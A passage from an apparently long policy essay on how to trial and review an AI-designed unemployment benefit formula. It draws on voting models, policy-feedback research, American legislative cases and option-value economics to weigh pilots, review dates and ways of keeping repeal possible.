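In his numerical example, winners gain 0.1 a year, losers lose 1, and the safe policy yields nothing. The risky policy is better on average if the chance of winning is above 90.91%, but the three voters refuse it unless the chance is above 90.95%. The gap is tiny and appears only when losses are very large and news arrives slowly. But it shows that the right to stop protects people only if those who want to stop have the votes. If the risky policy needs everyone's consent, its option value can't be negative, though a single loser can then end it for everybody else.

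### A required majority that rises

No fixed majority threshold works best in every case. Requiring more votes to continue a trial makes the loser trap less likely but winner frustration more likely. Which of the two matters more depends on the payoffs and the odds.

Strulovici's remedy is to require more votes to continue as time passes, on a schedule the group fixes at the start. Even a good policy will have few known winners early on, so a few votes should be enough to keep it going. If it still has few winners after many years, it probably isn't good, and the requirement should be high enough to end it. He proves that the right schedule gives the group the highest possible total payoff. For the committee of three, one vote should be enough to continue for the first 7.3 years, and two should be required after that. Under simple majority rule, a lone winner would lose the policy after 3.8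 years.

Suppose nobody in a large electorate knows whether 60% of people will win or only 40%. If only 40% win, the average payoff would be 0.8 and the policy should end. If only known winners vote to continue, their share would grow as follows.

| Vote held after | Known winners if 60% will win | Known winners if 40% will win | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 13% | 15% |
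| 3 years | 42% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% | 35% | 50% |

This schedule keeps the good policy and ends the bad one at the first vote. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) treats votes as evidence about what a whole population wants, and it likewise finds that the best rule changes over time.

This is politically demanding, because after a year 20% of voters could keep a policy in force against the wishes of the other 80%. The defence is that a majority chose the schedule when nobody knew who would win. A minority can often block the repeal of an ordinary law too, but few people would see losing a referendum with 80% of the vote in the same way.

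The schedule also has to be binding. Strulovici shows that a procedure in which each vote sets the requirement for the next one can fail, because whoever controls a vote will choose a rule that suits them. A parliament that can amend any law by simple majority can't bind itself to a schedule, so the schedule would have to be in a constitution or something equally hard to change.

A rising requirement suits policies whose winners find out first. Strulovici also models the reverse, where losers suffer sudden disasters and people who have not yet suffered one become more optimistic. Because they ignore those already hurt, they may continue the trial for longer than is good for the group as a whole. The benefit formula could easily fit this second case, because a family knows when it has been evicted, but a claimant who found a job a month early cannot tell that the formula was responsible.

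### Simple majority in the laboratory

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a short version of the model on 96 students. The students played 15 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. Every player had an even chance of being a winner. The risky policy paid winners 500 tokens and losers 50, while the safe policy paid everyone 350.

A group that started a trial went through two stages. In each stage, a winner who had not yet received good news had a 50% chance of receiving it. The group then voted on whether to adopt the policy permanently. Half the students also voted between the two stages. In theory, this extra vote does harm. If exactly one player has good news by then, the other two should end the trial, because one of them might get good news next and leave the other stuck with the policy. The best rule is therefore to run both stages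 without a vote in between.

The students did better with the extra vote. After one piece of good news, groups ended the trial only 33% of the time instead of always. After no good news, they ended it 41% of the time, although the theory predicts they would continue.

| | Extra vote | No extra vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted when at least two players had good news (worth adopting) | 75% | 94% |
| Adopted when only one had (not worth adopting) | 22% | 36% |
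| Group's expected earnings compared with the safe policy | −3 tokens | −14 tokens |

The main reason was optimism. In the final vote, about a quarter of the players who had received no good news voted for the risky policy anyway, although their chance of winning had fallen to one in five. The extra vote ended some good trials, but it also ended some bad ones before the group could adopt them by mistake.

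Over the last five rounds, groups with the extra vote earned 8 tokens more than the safe policy would have paid, and the others about 1 less. The difference is small, since the safe policy paid a group 1,050 tokens. The students also knew the exact odds, which voters judging an AI-designed policy would not. Still, the experiment is a reason not to abolish votes during a trial just because rational voters would misuse them. A vote halfway through is a useful check if enthusiasm for AI is the bigger danger, but it could end a good policy early if the bigger danger is voters' fear of ending up losers.

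### Groups that carry on too long

Voters in Strulovici's model can't leave. Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, let people join and leave freely, and find that a group may then continue a failing experiment for ever. In their main model the risky policy is equally good or bad for everyone, but people disagree about how likely it is to be good. As failures accumulate, everyone becomes more pessimistic and the most pessimistic members leave. Those who remain still believe in the policy and have enough votes to continue it.

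With the same payoffs as before, suppose that someone who leaves gets 0.8 a year, and that people's initial estimates of the chance that the policy is good are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Members stay as long as they put that chance at 40% or more. The median remaining member never puts it below 57%, however long the policy keeps failing. Her expected payoff from the risky policy is therefore always at least 1.14, so she always votes to continue.

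They show that this happens whenever leaving is nearly as good as staying under the safe policy. In the example, any value of leaving above 0.71 a year is enough, however opinions are spread at the start. They illustrate this with the French Communist Party. As the Soviet bloc decayed, critics left the party or lost their places in it. The party stayed loyal to Moscow while its vote fell from about 20% after the war to under 3% in the late 2010s. Many other things were happening to the party, so the case is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

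Few people will emigrate over a benefit formula, so a national vote is closer to Strulovici's model. But a government might let districts leave the trial and then ask only the remaining ones whether to continue, or consult only the people still claiming. Either approach would produce a favourable result even if the policy were failing. Districts that left and claimants who gave up should still have a say at the review date.

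### Reforms that people oppose and then defend

Voters may also reject a reform at the first vote even though most people would benefit from it. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) use an example to explain how this can happen even when voters are rational and not risk-averse.

Suppose 100 people vote on opening a country to trade. Forty work in industries that will grow, and each will gain 0.2. The other sixty work in industries that will shrink. Twenty of them will move to the growing industries and also gain 0.2, while forty will lose 0.2. Sixty people will therefore be better off. But none of the sixty in the shrinking industries knows whether she will be among the twenty, so each expects

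(1/3) · 0.2 + (2/3) · (−0.2) ≈ −0.07,

and all sixty vote against.

Uncertainty can also lead a majority to adopt a reform that most people then regret. Over time, though, it favours the status quo, because voters who adopt a bad reform find out and can repeal it, while voters who reject a good one learn nothing that would change their minds.

The sixty would still vote against a trial, even though it would identify the twenty. They can foresee that the reform's sixty winners will make it permanent at the review date, so the second vote won't protect them. Promising to compensate the losers may not help either, because the majority that keeps the reform can later stop paying.

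An expiry date can reduce support for a reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people have to pay for retraining before they can move to a growing industry. If voters expect the country to reverse the reform, they expect less time to recover that cost, and may reject a temporary reform that they would have accepted as a permanent one.

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms that authoritarian governments imposed in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business opposed the reforms at first but later became their strongest defender. Stockholm's congestion charge also gained support once people had tried it, though self-interest played only a minor part in that change.

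Support for a reform after it has been tried is weaker evidence of its benefits than it looks. A comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, they will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start knowing exactly how they would fare. A vote to renew the formula would therefore show that people prefer keeping it to going back, but not that they are better off than if the country had never tried it.

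### Do voters read the results correctly?

In all these models, people draw the right conclusions from what happens to them, though the students in the laboratory did less well. To learn whether voters draw the right conclusions, political scientists have mainly studied retrospective voting, in which voters judge a government by how things have gone while it was in office.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters are bad at judging governments on their record. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. They estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by more than three percentage points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022). Because no president can control sharks, they concluded that "retrospection was surely blind", as quoted in Southern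 Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential elections*.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. Achen and Bartels's finding for New Jersey's counties in 1916 also became smaller and weaker when Fowler and Hall analysed it in other reasonable ways. They then ran the same kind of analysis on places and elections without attacks to see how often an equally large "effect" would appear by chance. Achen and Bartels had put that probability at about 1%, but the corrected figure is about 32%, according to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*

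According to *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), Achen and Bartels objected that Fowler and Hall had wrongly attributed to them a general claim about shark attacks. They also replied that coastal counties often differ politically from inland ones, so finding such differences elsewhere does not prove that the sharks had no effect in 1916. That is true, but these differences also make it harder to show that the sharks had an effect. Researchers still disagree about the case. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the 1916 attacks and their damage to tourism, notes that recent studies of "irrelevant events" have reached contrasting conclusions.

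In a 2009 study of natural disasters in the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. This is more worrying for policy trials than the finding about sharks, because governments control both kinds of spending. If voters judge the benefit formula in the same way, they will give it little credit for the evictions it prevents, and they may prefer a hardship fund that helps families after they have lost their homes.

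Voters can be rational when they react to events outside a government's control. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that such events change what voters can learn about the people in office. For example, a flood may reveal whether the mayor had maintained the drains. Similarly, a recession during the trial would let voters see how the formula treats people when jobs are scarce, and they could reasonably vote against it if it treated those people badly.

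Voters would be wrong to blame the formula for the recession itself. Suppose that 50% of claimants found work before the trial, and that in the recession 47% do so under the formula and 44% under the old rules. Someone who compares this year with the past will think the formula has lowered the rate by three points, when it has raised it by three. These errors don't cancel out across many voters, because a recession pushes them all in the same direction. New Jersey's voters had no comparison group, but a trial with one can show voters how the old rules perform in the same recession. The evaluator should publish the two current figures side by side and give less prominence to the change since last year. Even if some voters ignore these figures, a blind reaction as large as the one Achen and Bartels claimed would defeat the formula only if its support would otherwise have been below about 53%.

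## Why adopted policies are hard to reverse

Voters may read the results of a trial correctly and still find it hard to act on them. By the review date, some claimants will have arranged their lives around the benefit formula, the ministry will have reorganised its offices, and companies will be selling services that depend on the new rules. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a policy in force changes the interests and politics that decide its future.

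The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, turned it into a research programme by asking how policies do this. He distinguished the resources and incentives a policy gives people from its effects on how they understand politics, and examined both among citizens, organised groups and officials.

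### Beneficiaries who organise

Social Security, the American public pension, is the best-documented case. Richer people are usually more active in politics than poorer ones. But Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that older people on lower incomes were more likely than richer ones to write to politicians about Social Security, and to vote or give money because of it, partly because they depended on it more.

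In her later book, she argues that the programme helped turn older Americans from the least politically active age group into the most active. The programme gave them income, free time and a shared identity that parties and interest groups could appeal to, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, which publicises academic research. Older people also became healthier and better educated over the same decades, so Social Security can't explain the whole change. The reversed income pattern is better evidence of the programme's effect, because health and education would have made richer pensioners more active.

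The details of a policy's design can determine which groups gain a lobby. The AARP, the main American organisation for older people, sold health insurance to its members before Medicare existed and has since sold policies that fill Medicare's gaps. People who joined for the insurance also strengthened the lobby. Pierson also cites Bo Rothstein's finding that union membership rose quickly, and settled at a higher level, in countries where unions ran the unemployment funds. Parliament should therefore consider who administers the benefit formula as well as what it pays.

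A policy can also create organised opposition. American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives more aware of their common interests and revived the organisations that represented business as a whole.

### What people come to see as normal

American states banned smoking in public places at different times, so Julianna Pacheco could compare opinion in states with and without a ban. She found that bans made people more likely to regard secondhand smoke as harmful. People came to see not smoking around others as ordinary good manners, and the bans no longer needed defending as they once had.

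Experience doesn't always change opinions this way. After Medicare began offering prescription drugs through private insurers, Kimberly Morgan and Andrea Campbell found that older people who used the new plans did not support market-based reforms any more than those who stayed with the traditional programme. So we can only guess that three years of unexplained payments would make people comfortable with them.

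### Officials who know one way of doing things

When the Great Depression began, Sweden already had public works programmes, which its officials could expand into a broader job-creation policy. Britain had an established unemployment insurance system, which was much better suited to paying more benefits than to organising work. Pierson takes this comparison from Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol. In both countries, earlier policies determined what officials could do when they needed a new one.

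He considers this the least well established kind of feedback. General administrative competence transfers easily from one policy to another, so he expects earlier policies to matter mostly where the work is complicated, intrusive and specialised, as it is when assessing unemployed people for benefits.

### Commitments that are expensive to undo

Pierson took his most influential idea, that early choices can become locked in, from the history of technology. On the usual account, the QWERTY keyboard stayed standard even though better layouts soon appeared, because typists and manufacturers had already committed to it. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that favour lock-in, all of which can apply to a policy: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages in doing what others do, and fear of choosing the option that everyone else will abandon.

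American pensions show how strong the effect can be. Workers' contributions fund the pensions of people who have already retired. If a worker pays 100 a month for her parents' generation, switching to private saving would mean she had to save 100 for herself while still paying the original 100. Pierson argues that this double payment made privatisation unthinkable for Ronald Reagan. In Britain, alternating governments had prevented an earnings-related scheme from maturing, so Margaret Thatcher faced a much smaller version of the problem and shifted much of pension provision to the private sector.

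This kind of lock-in tends to silence opposition, because people rarely campaign for alternatives that have become impractical. An uncontested vote to renew the benefit formula could therefore mean that people like it or that they have stopped considering anything else.

Pierson warned that the research consisted mainly of persuasive illustrations and that nobody knew how common such effects were. Pensions also take decades to mature, while three years of an unemployment benefit would create much smaller commitments.

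### A model of policy persistence

Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence* that the common explanation for why policies last, that their beneficiaries lobby for them, is incomplete. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they should have been able to obtain it in the first place, so having had the subsidy would make no difference. Having the policy must therefore change how much people will pay to keep it.

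They argue that investment makes adopted policies hard to reverse. In the model, a company can work in either of two sectors in each of two periods, and switching sectors costs *s*. A policy makes the second sector more profitable, but costs the public more than the company gains. In the second period, the company can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The politician cares about both the country's total wealth and his own income.

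Suppose a training company can run ordinary evening classes or specialise in claimants whom the benefit formula sends on courses. In each period it earns 10 from evening classes, 14 from specialising if the formula is in force, and 6 from specialising if it isn't. Switching between the two costs 2. The formula costs the public 12 in each period, and the politician will give up 2 units of the country's wealth for 1 of his own. Whether he keeps the formula at the review date depends on whether the company has already switched to specialising.

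| | Company has not moved | Company has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Its profit if parliament renews the formula | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 |
| Its profit if parliament ends the formula | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| What renewal is worth to the company | 2 | 6 |
| What renewal costs the country overall | 10 | 6 |
| Contribution the politician needs | 5 | 3 |
| Result | The formula ends | The formula continues |

If π₁ is the company's profit from evening classes and π₂ its profit from specialising under the formula, the amount it will pay for renewal rises by

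(π₂ + s − π₁) − (π₂ − s − π₁) = 2s.

The company has already paid one *s* to move in and now wants to avoid paying the other to move out. Renewing the formula also becomes less wasteful, because ending it would now incur a moving cost, but renewal still leaves the country 6 worse off.

The company's expectations matter as much as its costs. If it expects to win renewal, specialising earns it 12 in the first period and 11 in the second (14 less the contribution of 3), for a total of 23, against 20 from evening classes. If it were sure that the formula would end, specialising would earn 12 and then 8, also a total of 20, so it would have no reason to move. A review date therefore discourages the investments that would undermine it only if companies believe that the policy could end then.

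The model makes strong assumptions. Only the company can lobby, because the cost to each citizen is too small to be worth organising against. Coate and Morris concede that organised citizens would prevent wasteful policies from surviving. A politician who cared only about the country's wealth would also prevent this, while one who cared only about himself would supply the policy whether or not the company had moved. With many companies, each may leave the lobbying to the others. In the model, politicians also sometimes refuse a policy that would briefly benefit everyone, because they foresee that it will outlast its usefulness. Citizens could reasonably refuse a trial for the same reason.

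### How often governments end programmes

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 American federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often cut, altered or ended them, and did so more often after control passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik estimated that a programme has a 4–5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially during its first ten years, when it is most vulnerable.

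At that rate, 34–40% of programmes would change substantially or disappear within ten years, but only about one in eight within three. Government programmes therefore do not live for ever, despite the saying. But the figures give less reason to expect that failed trials will be ended, because they count altered programmes together with repealed ones, and because ending a programme after a change of party is different from ending it on evidence that it has failed.

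The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, has survived, but Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress and the courts have removed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with little public notice. For example, Congress postponed a tax on expensive employer health plans and then repealed it in 2019. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it last. An expiry date involves the same kind of trade-off, because it may win votes for a policy at the start while making the policy easier to end later.

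### Three American laws and their fates

In 2001 Congress cut income taxes until the end of 2010. It extended the cuts for two years under a Democratic president, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for nearly everyone. The top rate rose only for single people with incomes above $400,000 and couples with incomes above $450,000.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected older people from very large medical bills. It had no expiry date, but Congress repealed it after seventeen months under pressure from older people, whose political strength Social Security had helped to build. Better-off pensioners had to pay for much of the new cover through an income-tax surcharge of up to $800 each in the first year. The surcharge began before the main drug benefit, and many of those paying it already had similar insurance.

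For 2021, Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 per child to as much as $3,600, made the full amount available to the poorest families and paid half of it in monthly instalments from July to December. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such payments, fell to a record low of 5.2%. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the larger credit and other pandemic aid had ended. The Senate was evenly divided, and one Democrat, Joe Manchin, refused to support the bill to extend the larger credit. The Census Bureau published the 5.2% figure in September 2022, nine months after the last monthly payment.

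Congress kept one temporary law, let another lapse and repealed the permanent one, so whether a law had an expiry date doesn't explain these outcomes. The timing of costs and benefits explains more. Taxpayers had lower rates for nearly a decade and would all have noticed an increase. Pensioners had to pay the surcharge before most of the benefits began. Parents received six payments, which gave them little time to organise or to plan around the money. The balance of power also mattered, because leaders of both parties wanted to keep most of the 2001 cuts, whereas the larger child credit needed every Democratic vote in the Senate. This interpretation is untested and rests on only three cases, which were chosen because their outcomes differed so much.

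The latest cases suggest the same mix of feedback and party politics. In July 2025 Congress made permanent most of the individual tax cuts of 2017, which would otherwise have expired that December. But it let an increase in health insurance subsidies lapse at the end of the year, although more than 20 million people received the larger subsidies and Democrats had fought for them through a 43-day government shutdown. In January 2026 the House voted to restore them for three years, with 17 Republicans joining the Democrats, but the Senate had already rejected a three-year extension in December.

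The July 2025 law also cut back the clean-energy tax credits of 2022. Nearly all Republicans in Congress voted for the cuts, even though most of the new factory investment had gone to Republican districts. Supporters of the credits had hoped that such investment would give Republicans a reason to keep the credits. The law let wind and solar projects keep their credits if they began construction within a year. Companies that had already invested therefore did better than those that had only planned to, which is roughly what Coate and Morris's model would predict.

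### The benefit formula after three years

Nobody has yet observed an AI-designed policy becoming entrenched, so applying this research to the benefit formula is conjecture. Some of the formula's risks, such as the loser trap, are common to all policies.

People may be less loyal to an opaque formula than to an ordinary benefit. Pensioners know what they would lose without Social Security. A claimant on 212 a week may not know whether the old rules would have paid her more, so she has less reason to defend the formula or attack it. If this is right, the strongest pressure to keep the formula will come from the organisations that run it.

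That pressure is most likely to come from the ministry. Under the old rules, officials could work out a claimant's benefit and explain it to her. Once a formula does this, the ministry may close the old computer system, and its most experienced staff will leave or forget what they knew. The best evidence for this loss of skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall, and benefit officials do very different work. But it suggests that even a few months of relying on an AI system could affect people's skills.

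The supplier of the formula could be in an even stronger position. If only its engineers can maintain the system, the ministry will have to ask them how risky it would be to switch it off. The supplier has an interest in the answer, and it could gain influence the way regulated industries do when a government depends on them for information.

### Keeping repeal possible

The most direct remedy is to keep the old system working. Suppose the formula turns out to be worse than the old rules by 20 million a year, and rebuilding the old system would cost 150 million. A government that looked only five years ahead would keep the formula, because the 100 million it would lose is less than the cost of rebuilding. Keeping the old system ready throughout the three-year trial might cost 15 million a year, or 45 million. That is worthwhile for this government if the formula has more than a 45% chance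 of failing. A government that looked twenty years ahead would pay to rebuild, so its threshold is 30%. Citizens who can't judge the formula beforehand have little basis for putting the chance of failure lower than that.

A trial with a comparison group keeps much of the old system running, because officials must still assess people under the old rules. They keep their skills and computer systems, and parliament can see that the alternative works. A staged rollout loses this advantage when the last district joins. Keeping a tenth of labour markets on the old rules after national adoption would preserve it for longer.

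Parliament can also limit what people may claim when the trial ends, for example by legislating that an award under the formula lasts only until the review date and creates no right to a similar payment afterwards. That makes repeal easier but leaves the poorest participants to bear the risk. It also makes the trial a less reliable guide to how claimants would respond to a permanent policy.

Compensating the losers from a reversal may be better. In the training company example, ending the formula saves the public 12 and costs the company 6, so the public could pay the company 6 and still be 6 better off. Coate and Morris show that a policy may not persist when the government has a sufficiently efficient way to transfer money directly. But companies that expect compensation will invest too readily, so the law should cap their compensation at a low level before the trial and reserve the most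 generous help for claimants.

The ministry should delay large investments until after the second vote where possible. It could rent computing capacity, sign contracts that end at the review date, and insist on owning the data and a working copy of the formula. Suppliers will charge more for short contracts, and some useful parts of the policy may be impossible to test without a large investment. A new hospital, for example, is much harder to try for three years than a new payment.

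Finally, ending a policy's legal authority doesn't help if its funding continues. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* reports that American programmes often receive funding after their authorisation has lapsed. The union campaigns for lower taxes and wants a commission to review every federal programme, but the problem applies equally to policies it might like. The law that sets up the trial should end the formula's budget on the same day as the formula. None of these measures helps with effects that survive repeal, such as the loss of a home.

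### When entrenchment is useful

All these safeguards make good formulas as well as bad ones easier to end. The larger child tax credit did much of what its supporters had promised, and it might have survived if families had received it for ten years. Social Security has lasted partly because pensioners defend it, and Campbell's research suggests that it has also made political participation among older people more equal. The trade reforms that Fernandez and Rodrik studied also won over the businesses that had opposed them.

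Some commitment is also necessary. People have to be able to plan, and a government that reopens every decision gives well-funded opponents another chance to overturn it. Companies that invest under a good policy and then defend it also protect its benefits for other people.

The case for preventing entrenchment is therefore strongest before the second vote, while parliament knows little about the formula. If the evidence then supports renewal, parliament could guarantee claimants' terms for longer and let the ministry close the old system gradually. It should be slower to take these steps than with an ordinary policy, because it would still not know why the formula worked or when it might stop working.

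## Irreversible effects and the value of waiting or testing

Even if parliament faces none of these political barriers and ends the benefit formula at the review date, repeal doesn't undo all of the formula's effects. For example, it doesn't give a family back the home they lost during the trial.

A review date fully protects people only against effects that end with the policy. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much effects that outlast a policy should change a decision. Their results support caution in some cases, but in others they support trying the policy on a few people as soon as possible.

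### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A claimant who waits an extra hour at the jobcentre never gets that hour back. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

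The most useful definition of irreversibility for policy is based on cost. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, call a decision irreversible when it is very costly to reverse. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree and can change over time. While a family is behind with its rent, the state can repair the damage by paying the arrears. After an eviction, it has to find the family another home, and if someone has died, no payment will undo the harm.

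It can also be unclear whether a repair has succeeded. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A secondary forest may replace it and look the same but have different ecological features. Whether the forest has been restored depends on what people valued about it.

### The value of waiting for news

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible projects with uncertain benefits, such as building on wild land. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected benefits of building now with those of never building. This leaves out the option of building later, when the government may know more. Michael Hanemann later stated the argument more clearly. The quasi-option value is the value of the information a government gains by delaying an irreversible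 step.

A small example with two periods and no discounting shows how this works. Adopting a policy brings 10 in the first period. In the second it brings 60 if the policy is good and costs 40 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Nobody can undo the policy's effects, and doing without it brings nothing. The government's choices are then worth

adopt now: 10 + ½ · 60 − ½ · 40 = 20

wait, then decide with news: ½ · 60 + ½ · 0 = 30

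wait, then decide without news: ½ · 60 − ½ · 40 = 10.

A government that waits for news gives up the first period's 10, but it escapes the loss of 40 if the policy is bad. If B is what the policy would bring in the second period, and E means the average over the possible outcomes, then for a government that has waited

quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 30 − 10 = 20.

If the government learns B before choosing, it can pick the better option in each case instead of having to make one choice for both. The quasi-option value can therefore never be negative, and it doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

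The figure of 20 is easy to misread as the gain from waiting, which is only 10. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference by comparing quasi-option value with a measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from the theory of financial options. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what someone gains overall from being able to wait and learn, instead of having to choose between now and never:

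Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(20, 30) − max(20, 0) = 10.

Either measure leads to the right decision if the government applies the right rule. With Dixit and Pindyck's, it should wait whenever the value is positive. With quasi-option value, it should adopt now only if

value of adopting now rather than never > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Traeger uses "simple option value" to mean what a government gains from still being able to adopt later, even if it learns nothing. Here that gain is 10. Since 20 is less than 20 + 10, the government should wait. If it left out the simple option value, it would wrongly conclude that adopting now and waiting were equally good.

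If the government in the same example can undo the policy and cancel the second period's loss by paying R, where R is no more than 40, adopting now is worth 40 − R/2. At R = 0 the policy is fully reversible and worth 40, because the government collects the first period's 10 and can still leave when the news is bad. Adopting now is better than waiting as long as R is below 20, so a policy can do some lasting damage and still be worth adopting at once.

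Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the idea to a wild relative of maize found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major virus diseases. Using partly invented figures, they gave preservation of its habitat a one-in-four chance of producing any benefit. Although the expected future benefits were $0.76 billion from preserving the land and $3.11 billion from developing it, the option value was $0.33 billion. Development was therefore worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

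There are few estimates from real decisions. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents implicitly wanted compensation for committing at once instead of a year later, when they would know more. This compensation came to more than 75% of the total they were willing to pay. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some people highly value learning before they commit.

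### When news comes only from trying

Fisher and Hanemann assumed that a government learns just as much by leaving land alone as by developing it. This was reasonable for wild maize, since researchers can study the plant only while it survives. But a government can't learn how the benefit formula affects claimants by leaving it unused. The main exception is that it may be able to learn from another country that has tried the formula. Each country would prefer another to go first, and if they all wait, none of them learns anything.

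If news comes only from trying, waiting is worth just 10 in the example. Suppose instead that the government runs a pilot on a tenth of the population, and that the results arrive before the second decision. The pilot brings 1 in the first period. If the policy is good, the government extends it to everyone and gains 60. If it is bad, the government stops, but it can't restore the participants, who lose 4 between them. The pilot is worth

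1 + ½ · 60 − ½ · 4 = 29.

The expected loss of 2 is the price of the information. The table compares the choices.

| | News arrives anyway | News comes only from trying | News comes too late for the second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot on a tenth of the population | 29 | 29 | 11 |
| Adopt for everyone now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopt for everyone now, if the government can undo it at no cost | 40 | 40 | 20 |

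*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) names the gains from the two kinds of news. The waiting value is how much better a decision-maker can do because some news will arrive whatever she does. Here it is 30 − 20 = 10, where 20 is the payoff from adopting now, her best choice without news. The testing value is the additional gain from the news that trying the policy produces. If no news arrives by itself, the pilot's testing value is 29 − 20 = 9.

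The pilot's success depends on how much testing a tenth of the population can reveal. If a pilot of any size gave a full answer, one covering a share s of the population would be worth 30 − 10s, so the smallest would be best. But Attanasi and Montesano think the chance of learning usually grows with the size of the trial. For example, an oil company that drills deeper is more likely to discover whether there is oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether felling a forest would wipe out a species.

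If the chance of getting an answer equals the share of the population covered, s, the pilot is worth 10 + 30s − 20s². This value peaks at 21.25, when the pilot covers three-quarters of the population, and is barely more than the value of adopting the policy everywhere. A pilot covering a tenth of the population would be worth 12.8.

A fairly small pilot of the benefit formula can estimate its average effect on employment, but a pilot large enough to reveal a very rare harm, such as extra suicides, would also cause much of that harm.

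A pilot can be the best choice when news may arrive either on its own or through a trial. Suppose there is a 50% chance that news arrives even if the government does nothing, and that a trial raises this chance by half the share of people it covers. Waiting is then worth 20, as is adopting everywhere, while a pilot on half the population is worth 22.5. Attanasi and Montesano find that being able to test often leads to less irreversible change, because a decision-maker who would otherwise have made the full change starts with only part of it.

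The last column of the table is the most troubling for provisional adoption. If the results arrive too late, the pilot has only postponed most of the first period's benefit, and adopting everywhere at once looks better by 20 to 11. More generally, a pilot on a tenth is worth 11 + 18π, where π is the probability that it reports in time. This is better than immediate adoption only if π is above one half, so parliament needs to know how long the effects take to appear before it chooses a review date.

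The figure of 20 for immediate adoption also rests entirely on the assumption that the policy is as likely to be good as bad. If the probability that it is good is g, then

adopt for everyone now: 100g − 30

pilot on a tenth, with news in time: 64g − 3.

At a probability of 25%, adopting now would lose 5, while the pilot would still be worth 13. With these payoffs, the pilot is better than doing nothing whenever g is above about 5%, and better than adopting everywhere whenever g is below 75%. Citizens who can't evaluate an AI-designed policy could therefore agree to a pilot even if they disagree widely about its prospects. Without timely information, they would have to rely on somebody's estimate of the odds, and the most confident estimate will often come from the designer.

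### Who bears the loss

The pilot's expected loss of 2 is small only because it is an average over the whole country. If the policy is bad, a pilot hurts fewer people than full adoption would, but it hurts each participant just as badly, and everyone else benefits from what happens to the participants.

The government could instead spend money on making the effects easier to undo. In the example, a fully reversible policy is worth 40 and the pilot 29, so the government should be willing to spend up to 11 to make the policy fully reversible. For the benefit formula, it could set up a fund that pays participants' rent arrears before their landlords can evict them. Because some families will then keep homes they would have lost, the evaluator should count each rescue by the fund as a harm from the formula. Otherwise the trial will make the formula look safe, and parliament may adopt it nationally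 without the fund.

### When delay also does lasting harm

Families lose their homes under the old rules too. If the formula would have prevented some of these evictions, waiting a few years also has irreversible effects on the people affected. In the example, the value of waiting for news is 10 higher than that of adopting at once, so adopting at once would be better if the delay caused lasting damage greater than 10.

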